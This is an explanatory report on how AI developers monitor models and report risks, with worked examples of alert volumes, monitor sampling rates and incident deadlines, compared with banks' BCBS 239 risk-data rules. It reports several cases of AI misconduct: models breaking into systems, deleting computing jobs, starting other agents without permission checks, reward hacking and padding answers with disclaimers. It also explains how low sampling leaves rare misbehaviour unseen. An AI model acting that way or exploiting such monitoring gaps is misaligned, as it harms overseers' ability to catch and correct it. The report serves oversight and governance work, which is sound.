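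GPT-4o's flattery was common enough that a few hundred conversations would probably have revealed it, if reviewers had been told to look for it. The 3/n rule matters more for rare and severe harms. It assumes that the conversations are independent and resemble those of the wider public. Ten conversations with the same person provide less information than ten with different people, and volunteers for an early trial may include few people in a mental health crisis.

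Many harms also occur before an update, so a company has to look for an increase in their rate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate, made after GPT-5's release, that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If an update raised that rate by a tenth, another 56,000 people would show such signs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 2.4 million users on each version, even if every user were classified correctly. A trial would miss even a larger increase if the harm took longer to develop than the trial lasted. Some of the troubled users in the Times's reporting had been caught up in their conversations for weeks or months.

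Releasing an update to a few users first limits how many people a fault can affect, but it also produces fewer complaints, which makes faults harder to notice for companies that rely on them. Anthropic's routing fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests for more than three weeks, and complaints rose sharply only when it spread. In a staged release, that fault could have gone unnoticed in the first stage.

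A company can find some changes before any user sees them by asking the old and new versions the same questions. Kaplan proposes that the tester first compare two samples from the same unchanged model, to learn how much the results vary by chance, and then work out how large a real change the test could miss. If the AI judge makes the same mistakes about both versions, most of its errors cancel out. In Kaplan's experiments on two small models, most of the noise came from variation in the models' own answers, so asking more questions helped more than improving the judge.

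Kaplan also found that a reasoning model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice answered much like one trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training examples were harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Changes to reasoning settings, like those in Claude Code and GPT-5.2, may therefore affect safety as well as quality. The reasoning cuts in those products were probably less risky than switching reasoning off, since a few hundred tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the change in behaviour in Kaplan's model.

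### What can now block a launch

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat deception, false statements, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only indirect measures or expert judgement and an A/B test looked good. These promises address both the missing test and the decision to overrule the testers, though the second promise depends on someone being willing to block a popular update. OpenAI also planned trials with volunteers before some launches, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

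Anthropic's new checks are more specific. After the 2025 bugs, it began testing new deployments for unexpected characters, because one bug had put Thai and Chinese text into English answers. In 2026, it promised to run a broad set of tests on every model affected by a change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also wanted more of its staff to use the public version of the tool.

These tests look only for problems that have already occurred or that staff have thought of, so companies still depend on users to report the rest. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) acknowledges that problems with tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks", and presents the update as a response to user feedback. No test had flagged the goblins. Anthropic said that specific, reproducible examples from users made it possible to find and fix the Claude Code faults.

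Users are good at reporting faults that annoy them. Programmers notice when a coding tool becomes forgetful, and Anthropic has a strong reason to listen to them, since Fortune (2026) attributes much of the company's success to their loyalty. Sycophancy is harder to catch this way because many people enjoy it. HH won its trial partly because people came back to it every day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users protested when OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, partly because they found its replacement cold. OpenAI has also been under pressure to please users. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

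## Continuous monitoring and reporting

Companies that rely on users to report bad behaviour hear about it late, and users can't report what a model does during training. Developers have therefore begun to monitor their models as they run, using other AI systems to check the activity and alert staff. For some dangers, this can cut the time it takes to measure them from months to minutes. People still have to interpret the alerts, tell the executives and the board, and sometimes report to a regulator.

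### From a detector to the board

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI described a new monitoring system with several stages. In the first, detectors examine a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of one). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are AI systems that use more computing power at each successive stage. The investigators check the model's actions, any reasoning they can read and the whole sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

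OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. If everyone meets these targets, a pause comes within about an hour of detection. However, the targets don't limit how long a model can misbehave before the system detects it.

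An hour is still much better than the seven months or so Anthropic took to discover the break-in by an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. It would also be quick enough to interrupt many long attacks, since Astra needed 29 hours for its first success against a hardened browser. But it is much too slow to stop a model from deleting files, which takes seconds. In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) write that how quickly Google DeepMind has to respond depends on the harm. Staff can review low-risk, reversible actions afterwards, but a monitor has to block a major cyberattack before it happens.

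The later steps are less precisely defined. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its incident plans include escalation thresholds, named response leads and on-call rotations. Under its Preparedness Framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees decisions about safeguards by OpenAI's leadership. The August description sets no deadline for informing either the leadership or the committee.

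In April 2026, Anthropic described a more informal reporting process. Researchers read the most worrying cases and escalate them as needed, and staff report strange behaviour on the company's internal Slack. They then decide how much effort to spend investigating. Anthropic is less likely to investigate a rare failure with no clear path to a major incident. This keeps attention on the serious cases, but whether an executive hears about a case depends largely on the judgement of the people who see it first.

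### How much the monitors cover

Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and the largest reinforcement learning runs, and did not monitor every model that was using tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Since 7 August, it has required monitoring whenever Astra uses tools.

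OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. The staged design helps limit this overhead because the most expensive investigators review only what earlier stages have flagged.

Anthropic has disclosed more about how much its monitoring covers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's document of the same name, lists the share of internal traffic that two automated monitors check after the fact. The first checks only the model's output, including its reasoning, and the second also checks the prompts.

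| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Output with reasoning from common agent tools | Output only | all |
| Other output with reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Significant actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

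A low rate can be adequate for measuring a common behaviour but is poor protection against a rare one. If a monitor checks a random share q of exchanges, and a model misbehaves in k of them, the chance that the monitor checks at least one of these is:

1 − (1 − q)^k

If a developer randomly samples 25% of exchanges, there is a 94% chance that the sample includes at least one of ten bad ones. At 0.2%, the chance is 2%, and the model would have to misbehave in about 1,500 exchanges for it to reach 95%. According to the blogger, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%.

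Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company gave too little attention to evaluations. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In August, it introduced a live detector that looks for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The detector blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

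Anthropic adapted a similar detector so that training would not reward the model for evading it, then added the detector to its riskier reinforcement learning environments. The company also extended its after-the-event monitoring to most other internal use of agents. Some training environments stayed paused because they needed a manual review or a newer version of the detector.

Google DeepMind tracks coverage (the share of traffic it monitors), recall (the share of misaligned behaviour that the monitors catch) and time to response. Shah and Flynn give no values for these measures, so outsiders can't compare Google's monitoring with OpenAI's target times or Anthropic's sampling rates. Google's prototype had retrospectively reviewed a million coding tasks, and most of its flags came from misunderstandings or overeagerness.

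Monitoring can also fail because it doesn't cover some activity. Anthropic's risk report describes an incident in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was neither logging this employee's AI use nor monitoring it automatically. The agent started other agents without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of this from the damage. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

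### A thousand false alarms for ten real ones

Dangerous sessions are very rare, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company runs a million sessions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. Its detector catches 99% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

true alarms = 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only about one alarm in a hundred is real. If each one takes a person ten minutes to check, the company needs 21 people working eight hours a day. Making the detector more sensitive would hardly help, since it already catches almost everything. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would reduce false alarms from 1,000 a day to about 100.

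A second automated stage can do some of this work. If it removes 95% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the true ones, staff have about 59 cases a day to read, nine of them real, which one or two people can manage. But the company then misses about four dangerous sessions a week, up from less than one. Each additional filter saves staff time but can lose some real cases.

Anthropic's published figures show the same problem at a higher flag rate. In April 2026, the monitor that reads both prompts and output flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic, and a second stage removed 95% of those flags, leaving about 500 for every million exchanges checked. Anthropic's researchers read about 50 cases a week in total, so the system also has to summarise and rank the remaining flags.

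That filtering had already hidden two real incidents in which Claude Mythos Preview deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The first-stage monitor flagged the relevant exchanges, but the pipeline did not pass them on to the researchers. Anthropic thinks the second stage probably dropped them because it prioritised the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. A company that judged its monitoring only by the cases that reached its staff would not learn about these misses. It can estimate how often they happen by having people read a random sample of the discarded flags.

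Human reviewers can also misjudge the cases they read. In 2026, Anthropic's automated checks flagged faulty training environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating, but reviewers dismissed some of these flags as false positives, so the faulty environments stayed in training for longer than they should have. Anthropic was creating new environments faster than its staff could judge the flagged ones, so in April it froze changes to its main set for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in that set for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and wrong settings, and put them back only after fixing them.

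Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. This should reduce wrong dismissals, but each flag may take longer to judge, and a company gains little from a faster detector if its alerts then wait for review.

### What a company can watch continuously

Continuous monitoring works best for things that leave a record as they happen. A company can watch for an agent trying to enter a forbidden system, a user repeatedly asking for help with a weapon, or a safeguard blocking fewer requests than usual. During training, it can also track how often the model cheats.

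In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The model was also earning rewards meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training and restarted from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these behaviors. A year earlier, it had not detected reward hacking in Claude Sonnet 3.7 until late in training.

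Most tests of dangerous capabilities can't be run by monitoring ordinary use, because someone has to give the model a hard task, and monitoring covers only what people happen to ask of it. If an agent breaks into a hardened system during ordinary work, the company learns that it can. But months without such an attempt are very little evidence that the agent can't, because it may never have had a reason to try.

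Some patterns become visible only over time. A person planning a cyberattack may spread the work over many requests that each look harmless. Anthropic has caught several attacks only by examining many requests together, and it is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days so that it can connect them. Customers whose arrangements prevent Anthropic from keeping any of their data would have to give up some privacy. OpenAI began monitoring whole sessions after its long-running model misbehaved in internal use.

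A company also needs to know that its monitors are switched on. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons did not run on traffic from the outside contractors who rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the filters would have flagged, so the count of flags would have been zero whether or not anyone had misused the models.

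Anthropic later ran another model over the transcripts it had kept. Excluding deliberate safety testing, the model flagged 62, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. A simple daily test of every route would have exposed the fault much sooner. If a company sends a harmless request that the filter should block, and no flag appears, it learns within a day that something is broken.

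Another incident at Anthropic shows the value of early detection. In April 2026, contractors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Halving the detection time would have shortened the exposure by about a week, while halving the containment time would have shortened it by at most 45 minutes.

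### What the board should see

In the worked example, the detector produces about 92,000 alarms in a quarter, of which roughly 900 are real. No director could read them all, and a director who read a few dozen would probably see only false ones. The board needs a regular summary that shows whether the system works, and an immediate message about the few urgent cases.

Google's three measures would be a good start for the summary. Directors also need to know how many incidents were confirmed, how long staff took to respond and how many alerts are still waiting for a decision. The company should always report coverage next to the incident count. Otherwise, directors couldn't tell whether a fall from ten incidents to five meant that the models were behaving better or that the company was checking half as much traffic.

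The company has to decide in advance which exceptional events go straight to directors. These might include a model escaping its test environment, a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or the discovery that a major safeguard was off. Without such a list, executives decide what counts as urgent while dealing with the problem, and they may have reasons to play it down.

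Anthropic already combines regular updates with prompt notices for reports by staff that the company has broken its own safety policy. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, including unfounded ones. If a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must notify the board promptly. The rule covers policy breaches, so a dangerous model would not trigger it if nobody had broken the policy.

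### Reports due on a date or after an event

Developers must also report to people outside the company. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, who work with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), propose a single format for the reports on internal use that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice require. They also propose that developers write a new risk report whenever they deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and explain in it why the deployment is safe.

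Continuous reporting would cover periods that scheduled reports can miss. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, and six weeks can easily fall between two quarterly reports.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
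| SB 53 | Calendar | Summary of internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, with a start date of 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Applies to companies that have signed |
| Anthropic's policy | Calendar | Risk report every 3 to 6 months | Company rule |
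| Anthropic's policy | Much riskier internal model | Analysis within 30 days of that judgement | Company rule |
| IAPS proposal | Substantially riskier internal deployment | At each such deployment | Proposal |

Under the EU code, the developer must also send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. When the Future of Life Institute reviewed companies' practices in late 2025, it found no published system for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the institute that it had set up a 24-hour contact procedure with government agencies.

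California's deadline runs from the discovery of an incident. If a company discovers a January break-in in August, it can meet a 15-day limit and still tell the authorities seven months after the break-in. Prompt reporting therefore depends on the company's monitoring, and a company with poor monitoring will find fewer incidents to report.

Outsiders may also have trouble finding out what a company has reported. On 2 September 2026, the office of US congressman Greg Casar published his follow-up letter to Anthropic about its models' break-ins. Casar asked which events the company had disclosed to any government body, and whether the three it had announced were the only ones. He wrote that Anthropic had not fully answered his earlier questions.

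Anthropic's risk reports are much more detailed than incident notices but take longer to appear. Each report describes the company's models as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. The report published on 14 August 2026 had a coverage date of 15 July. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier, but "now it seems like quite a while". At METR's doubling time, capability grows by about a fifth in 30 days.

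The delay can be much longer for a model that staff start using just after the coverage date. If the next report appears six months after the last one, the model may not appear in a published report for seven months, during which capability would grow almost fourfold. Anthropic's 30-day rule for much riskier internal models shortens this wait, but the 30 days start only when the company decides that a model meets that description.

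The company can choose to include events after the coverage date. The UK AI Security Institute's tests, in which agents attacked real targets, took place between 25 and 28 July, at least ten days after that date. They were still the main reason Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the August report. Anthropic thought its formal argument probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating as a precaution.

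### How often to audit, and when to reopen a safety case

Internal auditors check whether the monitoring and reporting function as the company claims. Gomez and colleagues distinguish between how often auditors revise their plan and how often they examine each area. Professional standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends reviewing it every quarter. Across industries, auditors typically examine high-risk areas every year and low-risk areas every two or three years.

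Annual audits of a frontier developer suit stable arrangements, such as who may approve a release. Quarterly audits give fresher results, but they are rare even in high-risk industries because each can take several weeks and takes up the time of the safety staff being audited. Gomez and colleagues would reserve them for the fastest-changing risks and for the period after a serious incident. An unscheduled review takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance. At METR's doubling time, capability grows by 30% to 40% during such a review, which makes it too slow for deciding whether to stop a training run. Reviewers can still establish why an alert went unanswered.

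Continuous auditing replaces some of these visits with automated checks. For example, software could confirm every day that each route to a model has its filters and logging switched on. This check would probably have caught Anthropic's eleven-month fault. Gomez and colleagues consider continuous auditing most useful for technical controls like these. It requires specialist staff, secure handling of sensitive data, and audits of the auditing software.

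A developer can also use new readings to keep a safety case up to date by linking each claim to the evidence that supports it. When a reading crosses a set level, the linked claim loses its support, and a named person has to review it and every claim that depends on it. An annual rewrite would leave the old argument in place for months after the evidence had changed.

Anthropic's August risk report already divides its argument about misalignment into numbered claims, which would make it possible to monitor them continuously. The first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as planning a harmful action without revealing it in their written reasoning. thezvi notes that Anthropic admits many of the other claims fail if this one is false. The company could regularly test how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and reopen the whole argument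 if the score rose sharply.

Software can find the affected claims within minutes, but people need much longer to decide whether the argument still holds. For a formal outside review of a risk report, Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February 2026 report, drew on a draft of Anthropic's internal review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions.

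## Banking's rules for timely risk data

Large banks have worked under international rules on the speed of their risk reporting since 2013. Their problem resembles that of AI developers because some of their risks can change within hours, while their boards meet only occasionally. Supervisors have checked the banks' compliance several times, providing more than a decade of evidence on how such rules work in practice.

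### Why banks could not add up their risks

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, other large banks needed to know how much they stood to lose. A bank might have lent money to one part of Lehman, traded derivatives with another and held Lehman's bonds through an office abroad. Banks' departments often kept separate records in incompatible systems, so many banks could not quickly combine them into one figure.

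The Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors agree on international standards for banks, responded with *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013), usually known as BCBS 239. Aggregation here means gathering and combining a bank's data so that the bank can compare its risks with the amount of risk it has decided to accept. Eleven of the 14 principles are for banks and three are for their supervisors.

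| Principles | Subject | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Governance and infrastructure | Oversight by the board, and data systems that also work in a crisis |
| 3 to 6 | Aggregation | Accurate, complete, timely and adaptable figures |
| 7 to 11 | Reporting | Accurate, comprehensive and clear reports that reach the right people often enough |
| 12 to 14 | Supervision | Regular reviews, powers to make banks fix faults, and cooperation across borders |

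The committee gave global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the whole financial system, until January 2016 to comply. It also urged national supervisors to apply the principles to banks that matter mainly within one country. Some countries never made the principles binding.

### How quickly a figure has to arrive

In Principle 5, on timeliness, the committee bases the speed a bank needs on how volatile a risk is and how much it matters to the bank as a whole, rather than setting a single deadline. Critical figures include total lending to one large company, the money that trading partners owe the bank, its trading positions and the cash it has available for payments. Loans to households usually change more slowly. The committee also lists system failures and unauthorised access, which AI developers have to watch for too.

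Under Principle 10, the board and senior managers decide how often each report should appear, taking into account how fast the risk can change. They should ask for more frequent reports in a crisis, when supervisors expect all the important reports on lending, markets and cash within a very short time, and some figures within the same day. A bank should routinely test whether it can meet these deadlines.

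Under Principle 6, on adaptability, a bank should be able to answer questions on demand in a crisis when its regular reports don't cover them, for example by adding up its lending to a given list of countries on a given date. Speed and accuracy can easily conflict, and the committee accepts trade-offs between them in exceptional cases, such as an urgent request about a new kind of risk, as long as the trade-offs do not materially affect decisions and decision-makers know the limitations.

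The board must also decide which reports it needs. It should know what those reports leave out and tell managers when the reports are not good enough. Directors who receive unhelpful figures for months without objecting therefore share the blame.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, later put a number on timeliness. The ECB's *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024) distinguishes how often a report appears from how long it takes to produce. If a monthly or quarterly report takes more than 20 working days, the ECB considers that a bank generally can't react in time. Together, the two periods determine how old the newest available figure can get:

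maximum age = time between reports + time to produce a report

This covers everything before the wait for the board in the earlier formula for the response delay. The ECB had seen many monthly reports take 40 working days or more. The last column of the table shows how much AI capability would grow over each period at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Report | Production time | Maximum age | Growth in AI capability |
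|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 20 working days | about 58 days | 1.4 times |
| Monthly | 40 working days | about 86 days | 1.7 times |
| Quarterly | 20 working days | about 119 days | 2.1 times |

An AI developer could therefore copy the form of the ECB's rule, but would need a much shorter limit.

### Ten years after the deadline

Few banks have ever fully complied with the Basel Committee's principles for risk data aggregation. In 2017, supervisors rated three banks fully compliant with every principle. The committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2020) found that none of 34 banks fully complied at the end of 2018, though 23 expected to by the end of 2020. By June 2022, two of 31 banks fully complied, according to the committee's 2023 report of the same title. That report came out seven years after the date by which the committee had expected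 compliance.

The count of two makes the banks look worse than they were. Supervisors rate banks on each principle from 1 to 4, and most banks got a 4 or a 3, where a 3 means that only minor improvements are needed. But progress had nearly stopped. *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete* (Kutler, 2026) cites a calculation by the consulting firm PwC that the average rating rose by only 0.03 points between 2019 and 2022. The average for timeliness fell. The committee thought that some of the changes in the ratings might be due to closer inspections and to weaknesses exposed by the pandemic and other shocks.

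The main technical cause was that many banks still ran old, separate computer systems and moved data between them by hand. Mergers added more systems. Several banks had no common definitions and could not trace a figure to its source. The committee also blamed management, because many improvement programmes had too little money and board attention. Some banks kept widening their programmes to cover new risks and other kinds of reporting, which delayed completion.

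These weaknesses mattered most during crises. When supervisors asked for more detailed and frequent data during the pandemic and other recent shocks, some banks had to go back to compiling it by hand, and might not have been able to keep doing so for long. One bank had mainly recorded totals for the whole group, and realised only during recent crises that it needed figures for individual trading partners. Banks had much the same problem when Lehman failed in 2008.

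Banks also tended to rate themselves more favourably than their supervisors did. Some considered themselves fully compliant while still running multi-year programmes to repair widespread faults in their data. Most of these banks had interpreted the principles as covering only part of their data problems.

The Basel Committee's January 2026 newsletter, *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, reports that some banks still struggle to produce timely, accurate and complete answers to unexpected questions, particularly in a crisis. The committee suggests that banks practise producing such answers in good times. It sets no new expectations, and attributes the slow progress at certain banks to resistance to change, divided responsibilities and inattentive senior managers.

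### Letters, inspections and penalties

Under BCBS 239, supervisors can order a bank to fix problems, require an outside review or make the bank hold more capital. They can also limit its growth, or delay a new venture until they are satisfied with its risk data. In the 2023 review, the Basel Committee found that supervisors mostly sent letters and required independent reviews. They very rarely used measures that would cost a bank a lot of money, even though several banks had made little progress. The committee recommended stronger measures for problems that had lasted for years.

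The ECB has gradually become stricter. In a review launched in 2016, it examined 25 banks and found that none fully followed the principles. In 2019, it wrote to all the large banks it supervises, and in 2022 it began a three-year campaign of on-site inspections that covered about a third of them. In its 2024 guide, the ECB warns that continued failure can lead to sanctions, higher capital requirements and, in severe cases, the removal of board members.

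Later that year, the ECB (2024) again singled out risk data when it set its priorities for 2025 to 2027. Kutler quotes its complaint that "some banks have still not addressed major shortcomings". The ECB planned further reviews for 2026 to 2028, with inspections aimed at banks where it had already found severe problems, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody. In August 2026, the ECB repeated that it might impose binding requirements or take enforcement action if a bank failed to fix a problem in time.

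The ECB sometimes carries out such threats. Mondaq's *ECB climate-related enforcement* describes a penalty from November 2025 for a bank that missed a four-month deadline to assess its climate risks. Penalties of this kind grow every day until the bank complies, for up to six months, so they suit rules about lateness.

Supervisors can also ask for too much at once. Starling Insights reports that the ECB planned a review from October 2026 of all the fixes it had ordered banks to make, to drop or simplify the less important ones so banks could concentrate on serious risks.

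Nobody knows how banks would have reported their risks without BCBS 239, so the record can't show how much the rules achieved. But it suggests that a deadline does little when missing it has almost no consequences. It also suggests that repairing a large company's data systems takes years, so a developer that waits for a crisis to start repairs will be too late.

### What an AI developer could copy

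Moody's *BCBS 239 in the agentic AI era* argues that the disciplines behind the principles may become more important as companies adopt AI agents, which rely on consistent data. That argument concerns companies that use AI. Applying the principles to the risk indicators of companies that develop AI is an analogy, because the Basel Committee did not write them for that purpose, and some parts of the analogy work better than others.

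A maximum age for risk figures would be the easiest rule for AI developers to copy. The developer would list the test date, the checkpoint tested and an expiry date, after which nobody should rely on the result, beside each figure in a board report. A bank's figures go out of date as its customers borrow and trade, but a developer's can go out of date overnight if staff start using a new checkpoint. The limit therefore has to cover the model version as well as the date. Anthropic's risk reports already give a coverage date. If they also gave an expiry date, directors would know when to ask for a new assessment.

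A developer could also prepare a faster schedule for a crisis and practise it. In July 2026, Anthropic had to search urgently for break-ins by its models, and it missed the one from January. If its directors had held a drill that spring and asked for every case in which a model had reached the internet during a test, staff might have discovered then that their search did not cover all the relevant records. Some banks told supervisors that regular drills helped them learn how to balance speed against accuracy and completeness.

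The ECB expects each important figure to have an owner who answers for its accuracy, completeness and timeliness from source to final report. The risk owner proposed by Campos and colleagues has a different job, which is to decide what to do about the risk. While Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off for its contractors, an owner responsible for a complete count of flags would have had good reason to ask why there were none. One bank in the 2023 review sends anyone who is unsure what a figure means straight to its owner, who must also fix any fault.

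The difference between banks' ratings of themselves and their supervisors' ratings is a strong argument for outside review. AI developers have similar reasons to judge their own systems favorably. In a large euro-area bank, a validation team independent of the people producing the figures should check the process, and internal auditors should check the validation team. Supervisors provide a further check and can test a bank by asking for a particular figure at short notice. AI developers have some internal review, but most outside testers depend on them for access and can't demand information at short notice.

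Developers may find this easier because they are much younger than most banks and have fewer old systems to replace, but they also change their systems faster. Anthropic already checks different kinds of internal traffic at very different rates, which makes it hard to produce a reliable company-wide count of incidents.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Banks have a large advantage over AI developers because they already measure many of their exposures in money. If one department has lent a company €40 million and another €10 million, the bank has lent it €50 million in total. The bank's difficulty is finding both loans in time. An AI developer can't add a score on a biology test to a score on a hacking test, and often doesn't know how much danger either score represents.

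The contrast is only partial, because the committee does not require banks to express every risk in the same unit and accepts that stress tests and mathematical models give only approximations. A bank's estimate of how likely a borrower is to default can be badly wrong, but the bank can at least check the size of the loan against its accounts. A developer has no equivalent record for checking a capability score, other than any harm that occurs.

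Under BCBS 239, a bank may use expert judgement in place of complete and accurate data only as an exception, and must document how it reached the result. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, rely on expert judgement for some of their most important decisions because tests alone can't settle them. If they followed the banking rule strictly, they would have to ignore some of their best evidence. They could still document each judgement, as banks must, so that an independent reviewer can examine it.

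The delays also have different causes. A bank can often speed up a report by connecting its systems and removing manual steps, but better data systems would probably have saved little of the 25 days between OpenAI's two assessments of Astra. A developer that set a strict deadline for testing and interpretation might get a less reliable answer.

The ECB expects a bank to add a margin of conservatism when faults in its data might lead it to underestimate a risk. OpenAI did something similar when it treated Astra as Critical because it could not rule that level out. A developer could make this routine by setting a lower threshold for any indicator that is out of date or rests on a weak test.

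The banking rules fit best where a developer only has to count things. The developer needs to know how many copies of a model are running, who can use them, which safeguards are on and what share of activity its monitors check. Like data on a bank's loans, these facts are scattered across many systems and can be added up. They also matter in an emergency, because staff at OpenAI or Anthropic would have to find every place a dangerous model was running before they could suspend it.

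### A sandbox-escape test under banking rules

A developer might apply the principles to a capability indicator such as OpenAI's test of whether a model can break out of 22 restricted software environments. The schedule below is invented for illustration.

| Requirement | What the developer might decide |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of hacking tests, who answers for the figure but does not decide whether to release the model |
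| Normal schedule | All 22 environments every week, with results in three days |
| Normal maximum age | 10 days |
| Crisis schedule | Five environments every day, with results in 12 hours |
| Crisis maximum age | 36 hours |
| Start of the crisis schedule | Any real escape, or at least three more successes than in the previous test |
| Completeness | A list of every model in use that has not had the test |
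| Independent check | Staff from another team repeat some of the attempts, and an outside reviewer can request a new result on any day |

At METR's doubling time, capability would grow by less than 7% in 10 days, so the normal schedule would be adequate for smooth progress but not for a sudden jump, such as the one from Sol to Astra. The completeness entry matters for such jumps because a model that staff began using the day after a weekly test would immediately appear on the list of untested models, and nobody could mistake the old model's score for the new one's.

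The crisis schedule is faster because it leaves most of the test out. Suppose that staff pick the five environments at random, and that a model always gets the same result in the same environment. For a model like Astra, which can escape from ten of the 22, the chance that the five include at least one of those ten is:

1 − C(12, 5) / C(22, 5) ≈ 97%

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For a model like Sol, which can escape from only one environment, the chance is 5 in 22, or about 23%. The short test would probably reveal a large ability within a day but would usually miss a small one. It would also miss attacks that take longer than 12 hours, as Astra's first successful browser attack did.

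Following the committee's rule on trade-offs, the owner would report the crisis result together with the number of environments tested and the time limit, so that the executives would know what it left out. A successful escape would justify acting at once, but five failed attempts would not justify relaxing the precautions, and the full test would still have to follow.

Even the full test might not measure the right thing, because its 22 environments could be easier or harder to escape from than the ones the developer uses in training. A fresh result would not reveal this, so the independent team should compare the test environments with the training environments whenever engineers change either. If they no longer match, the owner should mark the score as unreliable, even if it is only a day old.

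## Re-testing after a set time or a set growth in compute

The ECB sets limits in calendar time on how old a bank's figures can be. AI developers have also scheduled tests by calendar time, and in their early safety policies some promised to test again whenever the computation behind a model had grown by a set factor. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since dropped those factors. In late 2026, the debate turned to compulsory waits, during which a company may test a new model but may not use it to build a stronger one.

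### How to estimate effective compute

The simplest measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. That number understates progress because researchers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same computation. Effective compute also accounts for those improvements. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as the performance gain from training the baseline model with K times as much computation.

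To estimate K, a developer can train models of several sizes by the old method and record each one's error, meaning how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The errors usually lie close to a smooth curve. In a simple version, the error L falls as the compute C rises:

L = a × C^(−b)

The developer finds a and b by fitting the curve. It then measures the new model's error and works out how much more computation the old method would have needed to match it:

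K = (L_old / L_new)^(1/b)

Suppose the new model took twice as much computation as the old one, but the old method would have needed six times the old model's computation to match it. Effective compute has then grown sixfold, with a factor of two from extra computation and a factor of three from better algorithms.

A small mistake in measuring the model's error has a large effect on K. If b is 0.05, fourfold growth in compute lowers that error by only about 7%. A 1% mistake in measuring it could then make a true K of 4 look like anything from 3.3 to 4.9, enough to move a test earlier or later.

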